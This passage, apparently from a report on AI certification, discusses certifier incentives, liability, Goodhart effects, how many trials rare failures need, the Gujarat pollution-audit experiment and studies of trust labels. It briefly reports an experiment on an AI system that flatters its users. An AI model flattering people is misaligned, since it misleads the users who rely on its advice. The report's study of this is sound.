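| 1 | 630 | 45 | 93% |
| 2 | 693 | 83 | 89% |
| 5 | 700 | 167 | 81% |

With five certifiers to choose from, the strict check is hardly better than the lenient one, which gave 78%. Real certifiers probably make similar mistakes because they use similar methods, so a vendor would gain less from a second opinion than the table suggests. A vendor would gain more if it could find out in advance which certifier was most lenient.

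Bolton and colleagues find that two competing rating agencies can serve the market worse than one. A second agency could give investors more information, but it also gives the issuer another chance to get a flattering rating. They also find that agencies are more likely to inflate ratings in a boom, when more investors trust ratings and failures are less likely to expose the agency.

Lizzeri reaches a more favourable conclusion about competition. In his model, a monopoly certifier does best by revealing only whether quality is above some minimum, as a pass-or-fail mark does, while competition between certifiers can lead to full disclosure. The two results differ partly because Lizzeri's certifiers commit to a disclosure rule, whereas the rating agencies in the other model can misreport what they find. AI certifiers fall somewhere in between. Accreditation is supposed to hold them to their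 rules, so the case for competition depends heavily on how well accreditation bodies enforce them.

Bolton and colleagues also consider reforms. If the client pays in advance, whatever the result, the agency no longer earns more by inflating the rating. This does not stop shopping, so agencies would also have to publish every rating they produce. Advance payment has a drawback as well, since an agency that gets its money regardless has less reason to do careful work, and someone may need to supervise its methods. The EU's AI Act restricts shopping in a different way. A provider that applies to a notified body must declare that it has not lodged the same application with another, and notified bodies must tell one another about refusals. (An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, which the next section describes, changed how pollution auditors were chosen and paid.)

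### Reputation and liability

Certifiers usually reply that selling false certificates would be foolish because their business depends on trust. Suppose a certifier expects $2 million in future profits and could earn an extra $100,000 by passing an unsafe tool. If getting caught would end its business, cheating pays only when the chance of getting caught is below 5%.

Strausz (2004), in *Honest Certification and the Threat of Capture*, studied this trade-off, and his examples include firms that certify companies to ISO standards. He found that honesty requires high fees, sometimes higher than the fee that would maximise a monopolist's profit from honest work, because a certifier with thin margins has little to lose. Honesty is also easier to sustain when one certifier handles most of the work, because it has more future business at stake. By this reasoning, a price war among AI certifiers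 would be bad for buyers. Pollrich and Wagner add that a less precise certificate can make a certifier harder to corrupt, because it limits the bribes a client would pay, for example by offering no top grade to buy.

Strausz thinks corrupt certification is relatively rare in practice. But in his model, buyers always discover a product's true quality after buying it, and they stop trusting a certifier that lied. Such discovery is plausible if an agent sends applicants' medical details to strangers. But if a tool ranks older applicants a few places too low, the chance of exposure could easily be below 5%.

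A certifier's incentive to be strict also depends on where its income comes from. Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet (2009), in *Rating the raters*, found that reputation disciplines a rating agency only if enough of its income comes from something other than rating complex products. When rating such products is a major source of income, an agency with a good enough reputation always inflates its ratings, because it has reputation to spare. If this carries over to AI, a certifier such as BSI, which does a lot of other work, has a stronger reason to be strict than a firm whose only income is from AI certificates.

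Cole and Cooley, in *Rating Agencies*, defend the system in which issuers pay for their own ratings. They argue that reputation keeps ratings sound, although some distortion remains because issuers can withhold ratings they dislike. They worry more about regulators' reliance on ratings. AI certificates could have a similar problem, because a company that needs a certified supplier only to satisfy its own compliance department has no reason to prefer a strict certifier and may prefer a cheap one.

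Liability can widen the cost gap between safe and unsafe developers when paperwork alone leaves it too small. Take the certificate that costs a safe developer 60 and an unsafe one 70. Suppose a certified developer that causes harm must pay 200 to the customers who relied on the certificate, and that this happens to 25% of unsafe developers and 1% of safe ones. An unsafe developer then expects to pay 50, which turns its gain of 30 into a loss of 20. A safe developer expects to pay 2 and still gains 38. As with reputation, this works only if someone discovers the harm and traces it to the developer. Coglianese and Lazer note that liability alone is sometimes too weak to make firms behave well, especially for problems such as pollution.

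Some proposals would reverse this effect. *Market Development*, from the US telecommunications agency NTIA, suggests that if legislators created a "safe harbor" from legal liability, certification could in some cases be the basis for it. The protection is meant to encourage developers to take part, but it is worth most to those that expect to cause harm. Suppose an uncertified developer expects to pay 50 in damages if its system is unsafe and 2 if it is safe. If the certificate cancels these payments, it becomes worth 150 to the unsafe developer and 102 to the safe one. Even the certificate that costs the safe developer 60 and the unsafe one 140 would then fail to separate them, because both would gain by getting it, so a safe harbor needs a stricter check than an ordinary trust mark does.

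### The case for rules about process

Coglianese and Lazer explain when rules about paperwork make sense, even though paperwork is easy to produce. A regulator can require particular equipment or methods, set limits on results, or require firms to plan for risks and manage them. Coglianese and Lazer call the last approach management-based regulation. The best choice depends on how alike the firms are and how easily the regulator can measure results.

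| | Firms are alike and technology is stable | Firms differ or technology changes fast |
|---|---|---|
| Results are cheap to measure | Rules about equipment or results | Rules about results |
| Results are costly to measure | Rules about equipment | Rules about management |

Hiring tools fit the bottom right of the table. Vendors build them in different ways and change them often, and nobody can easily observe how well rejected applicants would have done. The vendor knows far more than a regulator about where its tool is likely to go wrong, so it makes sense to require the vendor to look for those problems. For a camera that reads number plates, however, an assessor can compare the readings with the plates, so a limit on errors would be simpler than an audit of the manufacturer's procedures.

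One of Coglianese and Lazer's main cases was food safety. American meat inspectors used to look at and smell carcasses, which does not reveal bacteria. Laboratory tests do, but the meat sometimes has to leave the plant before the results arrive. In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture therefore required each plant to find the points in its process where contamination could occur, set limits for them, monitor them and keep records. The department found that *Salmonella* in meat then fell by about 10% to 60%, depending on the product. The main bacterial illnesses from food fell by 23% between 1996 and 2001.

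These figures are encouraging, but they are only before-and-after comparisons, and Coglianese and Lazer warn that other causes could explain them. For example, a Massachusetts law required firms to plan how to use fewer toxic chemicals. Toxic emissions in the state fell by 87% in the 1990s, but many other New England states also did better than the national average without a comparable law.

The food rules also applied to every plant, and the government could take its own samples and punish violations, whereas ISO/IEC 42001 is voluntary and the auditor works for the client. Management rules may be the best tool a regulator has when it can't measure results. That is a reason to require good management, but it doesn't tell a buyer how much safer a certified vendor is. If results are hard for a regulator to measure, so is the link between management and results.

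### Procedures on paper and in practice

When the Department of Agriculture reviewed 47 plants in depth in 2000 and 2001, it found significant violations at 44, and 42 of those had incomplete hazard analyses. The department had inspectors in every plant, but they could judge only whether a plant followed its food safety plan, not whether the plan was adequate. Inspectors visited fish processors once a year, and in about half of the visits the production line they had chosen was not running, so they read the paperwork instead.

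Coglianese and Lazer also identify a problem with relying on a firm's own expertise, which is that the firm can leave a hazard out of its plan without being caught if nobody else is expert enough to find it. For example, the engineer who discovers that a hiring tool marks down people with career gaps may be the only person who would ever have discovered it.

Sociologists have a broader explanation for the gap between plans and practice. In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), Meyer and Rowan argued that many organisations adopt formal structures because others expect them to. Having the right department or procedure brings legitimacy and resources and helps the organisation survive, whether or not it improves the work. When the structure gets in the way of the work, organisations keep the two separate, which sociologists call decoupling. The "myth" in the paper's subtitle is the shared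 belief that such structures are the rational way to run things.

A hiring vendor could drift into this without any dishonesty. Customers ask whether it has an AI ethics committee, so it sets one up. The committee meets every quarter, keeps minutes and approves a bias policy, so the vendor can give an auditor every document requested, all of them accurate. But the engineers have a release to finish, and nobody on the committee has the authority to delay it.

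In *The Audit Society* (1997), Michael Power, a professor of accounting, made the related argument that auditors increasingly check an organisation's own system for controlling its work, because checking the work itself is expensive. Organisations respond by making themselves easy to audit. Power warned that the audited system may then have little to do with the real work, or that the audit may take over the real work, so that staff spend their time on whatever leaves a good record.

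Decoupling explains why paperwork costs safe and unsafe developers nearly the same amount. If a vendor can keep its documents separate from its product, the state of the product hardly affects what the documents cost. But neither Meyer and Rowan nor Power showed that this happens in most certified firms, and an auditor can check for it, for example by asking for a release that the bias policy delayed. If a vendor has shipped thirty releases without delaying any, its tool may be excellent, or its staff may not be using the policy.

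### What tests leave out

Testing the system avoids some of these problems, because a vendor cannot pass by writing a better policy. But vendors can adapt to tests too. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical relationships tend to break down once a government relies on them to control the economy. "Goodhart's law" now refers to the general point that a measure becomes less reliable when it becomes a target.

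A bias test that changes only the names on job applications may be a good guide to a hiring tool's fairness while vendors do not know about the test. Once a certificate depends on it, a vendor can delete names before the tool reads the applications. The tool will then pass, but it may still favour men because of the sports they list or the way they describe their work.

In 1991, the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom argued that when only one of a person's tasks is measured and rewarded, strong rewards can draw effort away from the others. For example, they discussed how teachers may neglect curiosity and creative thinking if their pay depends on their pupils' test scores.

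Suppose the hiring vendor has 100 days of engineering time for reducing bias, and the certificate covers sex but not age. If the vendor spends 50 days on each, about 170 women and 170 older people a year are still unfairly rejected. To do better on the certificate's test, it spends 90 days on sex and 10 on age, and about 100 women and 500 older people are unfairly rejected. The test result improves, but total unfair rejections rise from 340 to 600. These numbers are invented, and the certificate could instead reduce the total if it persuaded the vendor to spend 200 days rather than 100. Scheme owners can limit the problem by changing the tests often, keeping some secret and covering more kinds of harm.

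### How many trials a rare failure needs

Even a test that nobody can prepare for can miss rare failures. Suppose the hiring agent must not send one applicant's medical details to another in more than 1 in 10,000 conversations. A tester runs 10,000 conversations and sees no leak. This is not enough to show that the agent meets the limit, because an agent that leaks at exactly that rate would show no leaks in 37% of such tests.

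For an agent that fails with probability p, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. To rule out a failure rate of p at 95% confidence, the tester needs enough trials to bring this chance down to 5%. That takes about 3/p trials, which statisticians call the rule of three. (The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.) For a rate of 1 in 10,000, the tester needs about 30,000 trials without a failure, and for a rate of 1 in a million, about 3 million.

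A safe agent can also fail this test. If its true leak rate is 1 in 20,000, half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of getting through 30,000 trials without a leak. A single leak raises the number of trials needed to about 47,000.

Thirty thousand trials are practical if a program can run the conversations and recognise a leak. If a person has to judge each one, at five minutes apiece, the judging takes 2,500 hours. The trials must also resemble real use, and strictly speaking the tester has to start again when the vendor changes the model. AIUC's roughly 5,000 scenarios are too few to support a claim about a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, even if they were random and an agent passed them all.

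Assessors may be unable to run enough realistic trials for the worst disasters. Coglianese and Lazer make a similar point about chemical plants, where accidents are already unlikely and no simple test shows whether a plant handles its chemicals safely. Assessors then have to rely on evidence about design and management, which is easier to fake. They can still test the parts, for example by checking thousands of times whether the agent's access controls block a forbidden request, rather than waiting for a one-in-a-million leak. The result is evidence about the whole system only if the assessor is right about how the parts work together.

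### The Digital Trust Council's review of ten AI instruments

*Closing the AI Trust Gap*, which the Digital Trust Council published in July 2026, examines whether existing schemes assess real-world results as well as process and tests. Papakonstantinou and colleagues compared ten instruments, including the EU AI Act, ISO/IEC 42001, the IEEE's CertifAIEd and the Swiss Digital Trust Label. They rated each strong, partial or none on several dimensions, such as impact, assurance and value as a market signal. They found the instruments strong on process and risk management, but that "outcome assurance is absent".

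On impact, eight of the ten instruments got "partial" and two, ISO/IEC 42001 and the HELM Safety benchmark, got "none". The paper's conclusion calls outcome assurance "thin" rather than absent.

The method also has weaknesses. The ratings are based on public documents, and the reasons for them are in a separate annex. The text refers to eight dimensions, but the results table has seven. The selection covers different types of instrument, so it includes guidance and principles that were never meant to certify anything. It leaves out AIUC-1 and TRUSTED AI, which do more testing than most schemes. At least one rating, "none" for ISO/IEC 42001 as a market signal, is hard to accept because AWS and Anthropic advertise their certificates and Microsoft requires one from some suppliers.

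The authors also have an interest in the answer. One of them, Catherine Feldman, founded the Digital Trust Council, and Berkman Klein Center's *Catherine Feldman*, a profile from a Harvard research centre, says she leads a collaboration to develop certifications for trustworthy AI. The paper endorses no particular scheme but concludes that the market needs independent certification based on outcomes. That interest does not make the finding wrong, and readers can check much of it against the schemes' own rules.

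Papakonstantinou and colleagues looked for proof that a system benefits the people it serves, which is different from proof that it is safe. A hiring tool could treat every applicant fairly and still be useless to employers. Another could do good overall by saving 10,000 applicants weeks of waiting, yet be unsafe for the 200 older applicants it unfairly rejects. A scheme that demands proof of benefit could therefore still miss serious harm. The evidence that certificates rarely depend on safety in real use comes from the schemes' own rules, such as the AI Act's rules on monitoring.

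The paper proposes certificates with several tiers, in which the higher ones require stronger evidence of outcomes. It also recommends that buyers, investors and insurers use the certificate in their decisions. SOC 2 became almost compulsory for many software companies in this way, because large customers asked for it. Spence's condition is a reason for some caution, because the check has to be hard for unsafe developers to pass before that demand arrives. The proposed base tier would rely on evidence that many responsible companies already produce, such as risk registers and incident records, and an unsafe developer could probably assemble much of it with little more effort than a safe one. Telling the two apart would therefore depend mostly on the higher tiers, and Papakonstantinou and colleagues acknowledge that no mature, widely adopted set of measures exists for the benefits those tiers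 would certify.

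## Experiments and surveys: auditors' incentives and readers' trust

In theory, certifiers who depend on their clients for work tend to be lenient. Researchers measured how lenient pollution auditors were in the Indian state of Gujarat, and what happened when the auditors' incentives changed.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court introduced yearly environmental audits for factories likely to pollute heavily. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured air and water pollutants and sent the results to the regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. Audit teams needed science or engineering degrees and a new certificate every two years, and an auditor who filed false reports could be barred from auditing.

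Factories paid about 24,000 rupees (then roughly $480) for an audit, but taking and analysing the samples properly cost about 40,000 rupees at a typical textile plant. Auditors who charged so little had probably not made all the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, report a two-year experiment that they ran with the regulator in 2009 and 2010. It covered 473 plants, most of them textile factories. Chance put 233 plants under a reformed audit, and the other 240 kept the ordinary one. The reform had four parts:

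1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges made surprise visits to re-measure 20% of the readings, typically ten days after the auditor.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the re-measurements got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter got 40,000 and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

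Towards the end, the colleges also re-measured a sample of plants under the ordinary system, without warning the auditors or passing the results to the regulator. The comparison therefore shows what auditors wrote when they expected nobody to check.

The ordinary auditors reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit for dust from boiler chimneys, with 73% just below it, at 75% to 100% of the limit. When the colleges measured the same chimneys, 59% of plants were over the limit and only 19% were just below it. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as compliant. The reform cut this figure by 23 percentage points, or about 80%.

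These results allow estimates of the two numbers that matter most to readers of an audit report: how many violations go unreported and how often a "compliant" verdict is correct.

| | Ordinary audits | Reformed audits |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit when re-measured | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Readings that auditors reported as within the limit | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| Violations that auditors passed | 65% | 14% |
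| "Compliant" readings that were true | 66% | 92% |

The last two rows assume that no auditor reported a compliant reading as a violation. If some did, auditors passed more violations than the table shows.

In the earlier example of 1,000 hiring tools, the lenient check passed 60% of unsafe tools and the strict one passed 15%. Those figures were invented, and it is a coincidence that Gujarat's are so close to them. But the Gujarat figures show that real audits can be as bad as the lenient check, and that audits of the same pollutants under the same legal limits can be nearly as good as the strict one.

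The auditors' skills do not explain the difference. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at the same time. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's readings at plants under the reform with its readings at other plants over the whole experiment, and found that those under the reform were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance. This matters for AI because much of ISO/IEC 42006 concerns auditors' education, experience and training, and Gujarat's auditors had the required qualifications but still filed false reports when the plants paid them.

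### What the factories did

About six months after the last audits, Duflo and colleagues measured pollution at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary between plants) lower under the reform. Most of the difference was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. Part of the result came from a few plants in the ordinary group with extremely high readings, and capping the top 1% of readings reduced the difference to 0.11. They think the extreme readings were genuine because those plants had long records of violations.

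The share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could easily be chance. The reform made the reports much more accurate without making many more plants compliant.

The reason seems to be how the regulator used its powers. When its own inspectors found a reading of more than ten times the limit, it threatened to close the plant or cut off its utilities in over 70% of cases. For readings up to one and a half times the limit, it did so in fewer than 10%. So once audits became accurate, the dirtiest plants had a good reason to clean up, but plants slightly over the limit had little reason to.

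An AI vendor may face no such penalty after an honest but unfavourable audit. If the certificate is voluntary, the vendor can keep selling without it. Honest audits would then inform buyers better, but any improvement in the products would depend on whether buyers switched to other vendors.

Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300, mainly from lower pollution. The regulator was persuaded and adopted random assignment and accuracy checks in January 2015, according to 3ie, a non-profit that supported the research.

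### Which of the four changes did the work

Every plant in the reformed group got all the reforms, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. The researchers would have needed groups that got only random assignment, only central payment and so on, but there were too few plants to give reliable results for each group.

When the accuracy bonus began in the second year, the pollution that auditors reported at reformed plants rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the trend. This suggests that the bonus made auditors more honest, but anything else that changed for those plants at the same time could also explain the rise. Auditors who had recently had a surprise visit at an ordinary plant also reported more accurately at other ordinary plants, which is tentative evidence that the visits mattered too.

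The parts of the Gujarat reform probably depend on one another. If auditors were assigned at random but nobody re-measured their readings, an auditor could take the fee and make up the numbers. Re-measurement wouldn't be enough either if firms could choose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency would still bring in clients. A certification scheme that copies only the cheapest part, such as assigning auditors at random, can't be counted on to reproduce Gujarat's results.

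### Re-measuring an AI system

Random assignment and central payment could work for AI without new scientific research. A scheme owner could collect fees from vendors, choose each assessor by lot and pay them a fixed rate. This would be a large change from ISO/IEC 42001 and AIUC-1, where vendors choose their auditors. Assessors would also need to be competent to examine whichever system they were assigned, which is harder when one client makes hiring software and the next makes robots.

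Surprise re-measurement and pay for accuracy are harder to apply to AI systems. In Gujarat, the auditor and the college measured the same pollutant at the same outlet with the same equipment. Two assessors testing the hiring tool for bias would first have to agree on what counts as bias, which applicants to use and which version of the tool to test.

Even if assessors agree on all this, chance can make honest ones look dishonest. Suppose the tool shortlists about 40% of applicants, and each assessor tests it on 500 men and 500 women drawn separately from the same population. Two assessors' estimates of the gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates could differ by almost 9 percentage points through chance alone, at the usual 95% level. With 10,000 of each sex, they could still differ by about 2 points. If assessors received an accuracy bonus based on the smaller samples, much of their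 pay would depend on luck.

The assessors could run the same test applications on a frozen copy of the tool, and their results would then match almost exactly. Comparing the results would catch an assessor who never ran the tests, a concern also raised by the allegations against the compliance start-up Delve, which a later section covers. But it would not show whether the tests were good. If the shared test set has hardly any older applicants, both assessors will miss the same bias against them and still earn the bonus.

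Access is another obstacle. Paris, Moon and Guo (2026), in *Don't Trust the Process*, point out that AI companies limit what outsiders can see, usually citing trade secrets, privacy or security, and that this makes it easier to misrepresent how well a system performs. The colleges' staff could visit a factory unannounced, but an AI tester often needs the vendor's help to get access. For some products, testers could come closest to a surprise visit by using an ordinary customer's account, so that the vendor doesn't know which conversations are tests.

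### What a label does to stated trust

Buyers and users benefit from better audits only if they interpret the results sensibly. In an early study, *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023) interviewed 12 people and then surveyed 302 Swiss adults, representative of the population by age and sex. Each survey participant picked one high-stakes use of AI (medical diagnosis, hiring or loans) and one low-stakes use (music, route planning or price comparison). Participants rated both from 0 to 100, learned about the Swiss Digital Trust Label, and then rated both again as if the systems had earned it.

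| | Before the label | With the label |
|---|---|---|
| Trust, high stakes | 49.4 | 58.5 |
| Willingness to use, high stakes | 52.9 | 61.3 |
| Trust, low stakes | 66.7 | 73.3 |
| Willingness to use, low stakes | 71.5 | 76.2 |

All four increases are statistically significant, but no comparison group rated the systems twice without a label. Some of the increase may have occurred because people who read about a label and then answer the same question again can guess what the researchers are looking for.

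The label also sets no general figure for AI accuracy. Participants who chose medical diagnosis could therefore trust the system more without learning how often it was right. Some interviewees noticed this and warned that a label without accuracy figures could lead to "blind trust".

de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black Boxes*, fixed the main weakness by randomly showing the label to some people and not to others. In three experiments, participants read about fictional systems such as MyJob, which decides whom to invite to a job interview. The label was for "trustworthy AI", in a plain version or one that listed seven principles. The table shows how much it raised answers on a seven-point scale.

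| Experiment | People | Label | Trust in the system's competence | Intention to use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 128 | Plain | +0.95 | +1.10 |
| 2 | 232 | Plain | +2.06 | +2.21 |
| 2 | 232 | With principles | +2.63 | +2.46 |
| 3 | 846 | With principles | +0.77 | +0.55 |

The effect was in the same direction in every experiment, but its size varied. The plain label had about twice the effect in the second experiment as in the first, although the system and the questions were the same. These two experiments recruited people through social media and personal messages. They may also be older than their publication date suggests, since *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, a master's thesis by Glaum (2024), already described two experiments on the same question. The third experiment, which used a representative British sample, found a smaller effect and is the best guide to its size.

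Even that figure may overstate what a label adds. de Almeida and colleagues told the comparison group that the system "has not received a certification label". Most products without a label don't advertise the fact, so some of the difference may be a penalty for lacking the label rather than a reward for having it.

Scharowski and colleagues found larger effects when the stakes were high, but the third experiment found no clear difference between hiring and music recommendations. It also found that people who had seen a labelled system trusted an unlabelled one less. The lower trust is fair if the unlabelled system failed the check, but a small vendor with a safe tool and no money for certification would also lose customers.

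### Experiments in which the label did little

In *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025) asked people for a decision as well as an opinion. They told 520 participants, recruited in Germany, to imagine they had inherited €100,000 and could let an adviser invest as much of it as they liked. The first group's adviser was FinBot, an AI with no quality mark. The second group's FinBot had a certificate from TÜV, the inspection organisation that Germans know from car safety checks, and the third group's had a mathematical proof that it took clients' preferences into account. The fourth group had a certified human adviser.

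People invested an average of €51,673 with the unmarked FinBot and €54,454 with the certified one. Chance could easily produce this difference of about €2,800, and the amounts varied so much that the certificate's true effect could be anything from roughly €5,000 less to €10,000 more. Trust was slightly lower for the certified FinBot, but not significantly. The mathematical proof did no better on trust, and the average investment with it, €56,020, was not significantly higher either. The proof did make people feel they understood the system better, though few could have followed it.

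Differences in wording may explain why labels worked for MyJob and not for FinBot. People who saw FinBot's TÜV certificate also read that it "does not ensure that FinBot functions correctly". MyJob's label had no such warning and came with an assurance that a panel of experts had checked the system against criteria for trustworthy AI. If the warning explains the difference, a label that states its limits may be much less persuasive. But the experiments also differed in many other ways, including the country, the product and the questions, and neither team varied the warning on its own.

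Who issues the label may also matter. *In seal we trust* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) found that seals on AI systems generally did not change trust, except among people who trusted the institution behind the seal. In *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), an interview study of AI labels, participants had mixed feelings about letting companies certify themselves. One said there should be a central body, so that not everyone could invent a label. A well-known organisation with a weak check could therefore win more trust than an unknown one with a strict check.

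### Good systems, bad systems and labelled systems

A useful label would make people trust safe systems more than unsafe ones. To test this, researchers would have to give people systems known to be good or bad, some with the label and some without. The experiments with MyJob and the Swiss label used fictitious systems, so their quality could not be known. People trusted the labelled systems more, but they would have done so whether the label was reliable or not.

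Tausch and colleagues also told people how their investment had turned out. Half learned that under FinBot or the human adviser it had gained 10% a year for five years, and the other half that it had lost 3% a year. Trust differed between these groups by 1.25 standard deviations, a much larger effect than the certificate's. Participants gave hardly any weight to the certificate and a lot to a single outcome, even though they had read that the state of the market contributed to it.

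According to OwnYourAI, a website that summarises AI research for businesses, research found that AI systems that turned out to be unreliable lost more trust if they were certified, because the certificate had led people to expect more of them. But Tausch and colleagues found no clear sign that a certified adviser lost more trust than the others after a bad investment. OwnYourAI's summary is weak evidence because it is second-hand, but the pattern it describes is plausible for faults that users can see.

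Many faults are harder to see. If a hiring tool ranks older applicants slightly too low, an employer who wrongly trusts its label will not discover the mistake by using the tool.

For such faults, the reader depends entirely on the check behind the mark. In Gujarat, "compliant" was much more often true after a reformed audit than after an ordinary one, but a buyer could not have told from the word which kind of audit had been done.

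### What people want, and what they think they are getting

People strongly favor certification when researchers ask them about it directly. In the Swiss survey, 81% said they would prefer an AI system with a label, and 71% that a label would make them more likely to accept its decisions. Tausch and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Todd and Seay in which about 71% of investors who had used automated advisers called certification very important in choosing a financial adviser. A second summary by OwnYourAI reports that both groups in a study wanted compulsory certification for high-risk AI, with tests in real-world conditions and frequent re-checks.

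These answers had no consequences for the people who gave them. When people had to decide how much of an imaginary inheritance to hand over, certification had no measurable effect on the amount. Wischnewski and colleagues found a similar mismatch with mathematical proofs, the kind of assurance people wanted most and understood least. The investment task was closer to real behaviour, but nobody could lose any money.

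Warning labels can also change how much people trust an AI system without much changing their behaviour. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports an experiment in which 2,610 people used an AI system that tended to flatter them. Some saw a label that disclosed the flattery or its effects. These labels lowered trust in the system slightly, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, and had little effect on how far people followed its advice. A label that only said the system was AI made no detectable difference. Certificates might work differently from warnings, but the result is a reason not to assume that a change in trust ratings means a change in behaviour.

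People may also misunderstand what a mark covers. Of the 12 people whom Scharowski and colleagues interviewed, 11 understood the label's "security" heading as its designers intended, but only two understood "fair user interaction" as intended. In the survey, 55% agreed that the label addressed their concerns about AI. The main gap was information about performance. One person wanted to know whether a system had been right 99% of the time or only 80%. ISO/IEC 42001, AIUC-1 and the CE marking do not require a system to reach a set accuracy figure.

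The same thing happened with early online shops. Tausch and colleagues describe a 1999 study by Houston and Taylor of WebTrust, a seal by which accountants vouched for a shop's business and security practices. Shoppers who saw the seal expected better products, although the accountants hadn't checked them. Houston and Taylor called this an expectation gap. People could make the same mistake when they see an ISO/IEC 42001 logo next to a hiring tool.

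Professional buyers may do better than the public. Tausch and colleagues suggest that they might respond differently because they have the time and knowledge to learn what a proof or certificate means. A bank's purchasing team can ask for the certificate's scope and the test report, which a job applicant cannot. But a team that needs a certificate only to complete its supplier file may never read either document.

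### Testing whether certification makes AI safer

The Gujarat experiment is the only one of these that measured real-world harm. Both groups of factories were subject to audits, so the experiment shows how much audits can improve when auditors' incentives change, but not whether the ordinary audits prevented any pollution or how much they prevented.

Answering that question for AI would require choosing at random which vendors get certified. A certifier with more applicants than it can handle could fairly draw lots to decide who goes first, and researchers could compare the two groups before the second was assessed. Suppose 30% of hiring tools are unsafe and certification reduces this to 20%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the researchers would need about 290 vendors in each group, or 580 in total, which is more than the number of factories in the Gujarat experiment.

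Researchers would also have to measure safety the same way for both groups, including the vendors still waiting. In Gujarat the colleges could put the same instruments in every chimney. For hiring tools, researchers would need employers' records of who applied, who got the job and how well qualified each applicant was. Employers would have to share those records even when the results might be embarrassing.

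## Observational studies of older certificates and ratings

Until someone runs such an experiment, the best evidence comes from marks old enough to have a record. Researchers have studied injuries in certified and uncertified factories, deaths in accredited hospitals, bad behaviour by websites with a privacy seal, and how drivers fared in cars with different crash-test ratings. None of these studies assigned the marks at random, so the results may mix treatment effects with selection effects.

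### A safety certificate for workplaces

OHSAS 18001 is probably the best guide to what ISO/IEC 42001 might achieve. It was introduced in 1999 as a standard for managing health and safety at work, and ISO 45001 has since replaced it. A certified company had to identify hazards, assess the risks, choose controls and keep checking them. The standard set no maximum number of injuries, just as ISO/IEC 42001 sets no maximum error rate, so certification was based on evidence about the company's processes. But injuries at work are much easier to count than unfair rejections by a hiring tool.

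In *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024) combined 1995–2016 records from some of the world's largest certifiers with injury data that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics collects from individual workplaces. Workplaces that sought certification already had fewer injuries and illnesses than comparable ones. The researchers estimate that certification then reduced injuries and illnesses by a further 20%, and reduced cases in which the worker had to change jobs or take on restricted duties by 24%.

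They used two methods to separate the effect of the certificate from the fact that safer workplaces sought it. The first was matching. BSI's *Management standards and certification proven to significantly increase performance throughout an organisation* (2022) quotes Toffel as saying that for each certified workplace, the team found a similar one that did not get certified. The team paired about 300 certified workplaces with others that had similar propensity scores, which estimate from recorded facts how likely each workplace was to seek certification.

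The other method, difference-in-differences, compares how the two groups changed. Suppose certified workplaces had 5.0 cases per 100 workers in the years before certification and 3.6 afterwards, a fall of 28%. Some of that fall might have happened anyway, because workplaces in general were getting safer. If the rate at the matched workplaces fell from 5.0 to 4.5 over the same years, the certified ones would presumably have reached 4.5 without the certificate. The estimated effect of certification is therefore a 20% reduction, from 4.5 to 3.6.

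The main weakness of matching is that researchers can match factories only on what the records contain, and the records don't show how much a manager cares about safety. For example, a factory might appoint a new safety manager who replaces the old machines and also applies for the certificate. If its matched partner has no such manager, researchers would attribute the effects of everything the manager did to the certificate.

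Matching on past injuries can also make certification seem to reduce injuries when it doesn't. If safer workplaces tend to seek certification, the uncertified workplaces matched to them come from a more dangerous group, and some of them will have looked safe only because of a lucky year or two. Their injuries later go up, which makes the certified workplaces look better by comparison. Toffel says the team looked several years back, which makes this less likely.

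Employers also record their own injuries. A manager who has just won a certificate may be reluctant to record a sprained wrist. A better management system could instead lead staff to report injuries that nobody used to mention, which would hide part of a real improvement.

Certifiers have used the study in their advertising. Bureau Veritas' *Harvard study shows health & safety management systems make for a safer workplace* (2022) says an earlier version "eliminates all doubt". That claim is too strong, and the certifiers' own association supplied the certification data. But the injury data came from elsewhere, and the study has a proper comparison group. *OHSAS 18001 Certification and Operating Performance* (Lo, Pagell and colleagues, 2014) also found that safety improved after certification at 211 manufacturers listed on US stock markets, with larger gains at companies with more complex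 operations.

### Less favourable results from Spain and Iran

Results for the standard were less favorable in Spain. *OHSAS 18001 certification and work accidents* (Heras-Saizarbitoria, Boiral and colleagues, 2018) used a national survey of 5,147 firms, of which 1,898 said they were certified.

| Accidents per 1,000 employees | Certified firms | Uncertified firms |
|---|---|---|
| Minor, with time off work | 54.3 | 62.4 |
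| Serious | 0.80 | 1.27 |
| Fatal | 0.59 | 0.05 |

Chance could explain the differences in minor and serious accidents. After the researchers adjusted for sector and size, certified firms had slightly fewer minor accidents, but certification explained very little of the variation between firms.

The alarming figure for deaths may come from a handful of cases. It seems to be an average of the firms' individual rates, so one death in a firm of five people counts as 200 per 1,000. About five such deaths among the certified firms would produce the whole gap.

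In the sample, 37% of firms said they were certified, which seems high given that Lo and colleagues report 56,251 certificates worldwide in 2009. If even a tenth of the 1.1 million Spanish firms that the survey represents had been certified, Spain alone would have had about twice that many. The share is high partly because the sample deliberately included many large firms, but some managers probably also said yes when they had some other safety system. Such mistakes would make certified and uncertified firms look more alike than they were.

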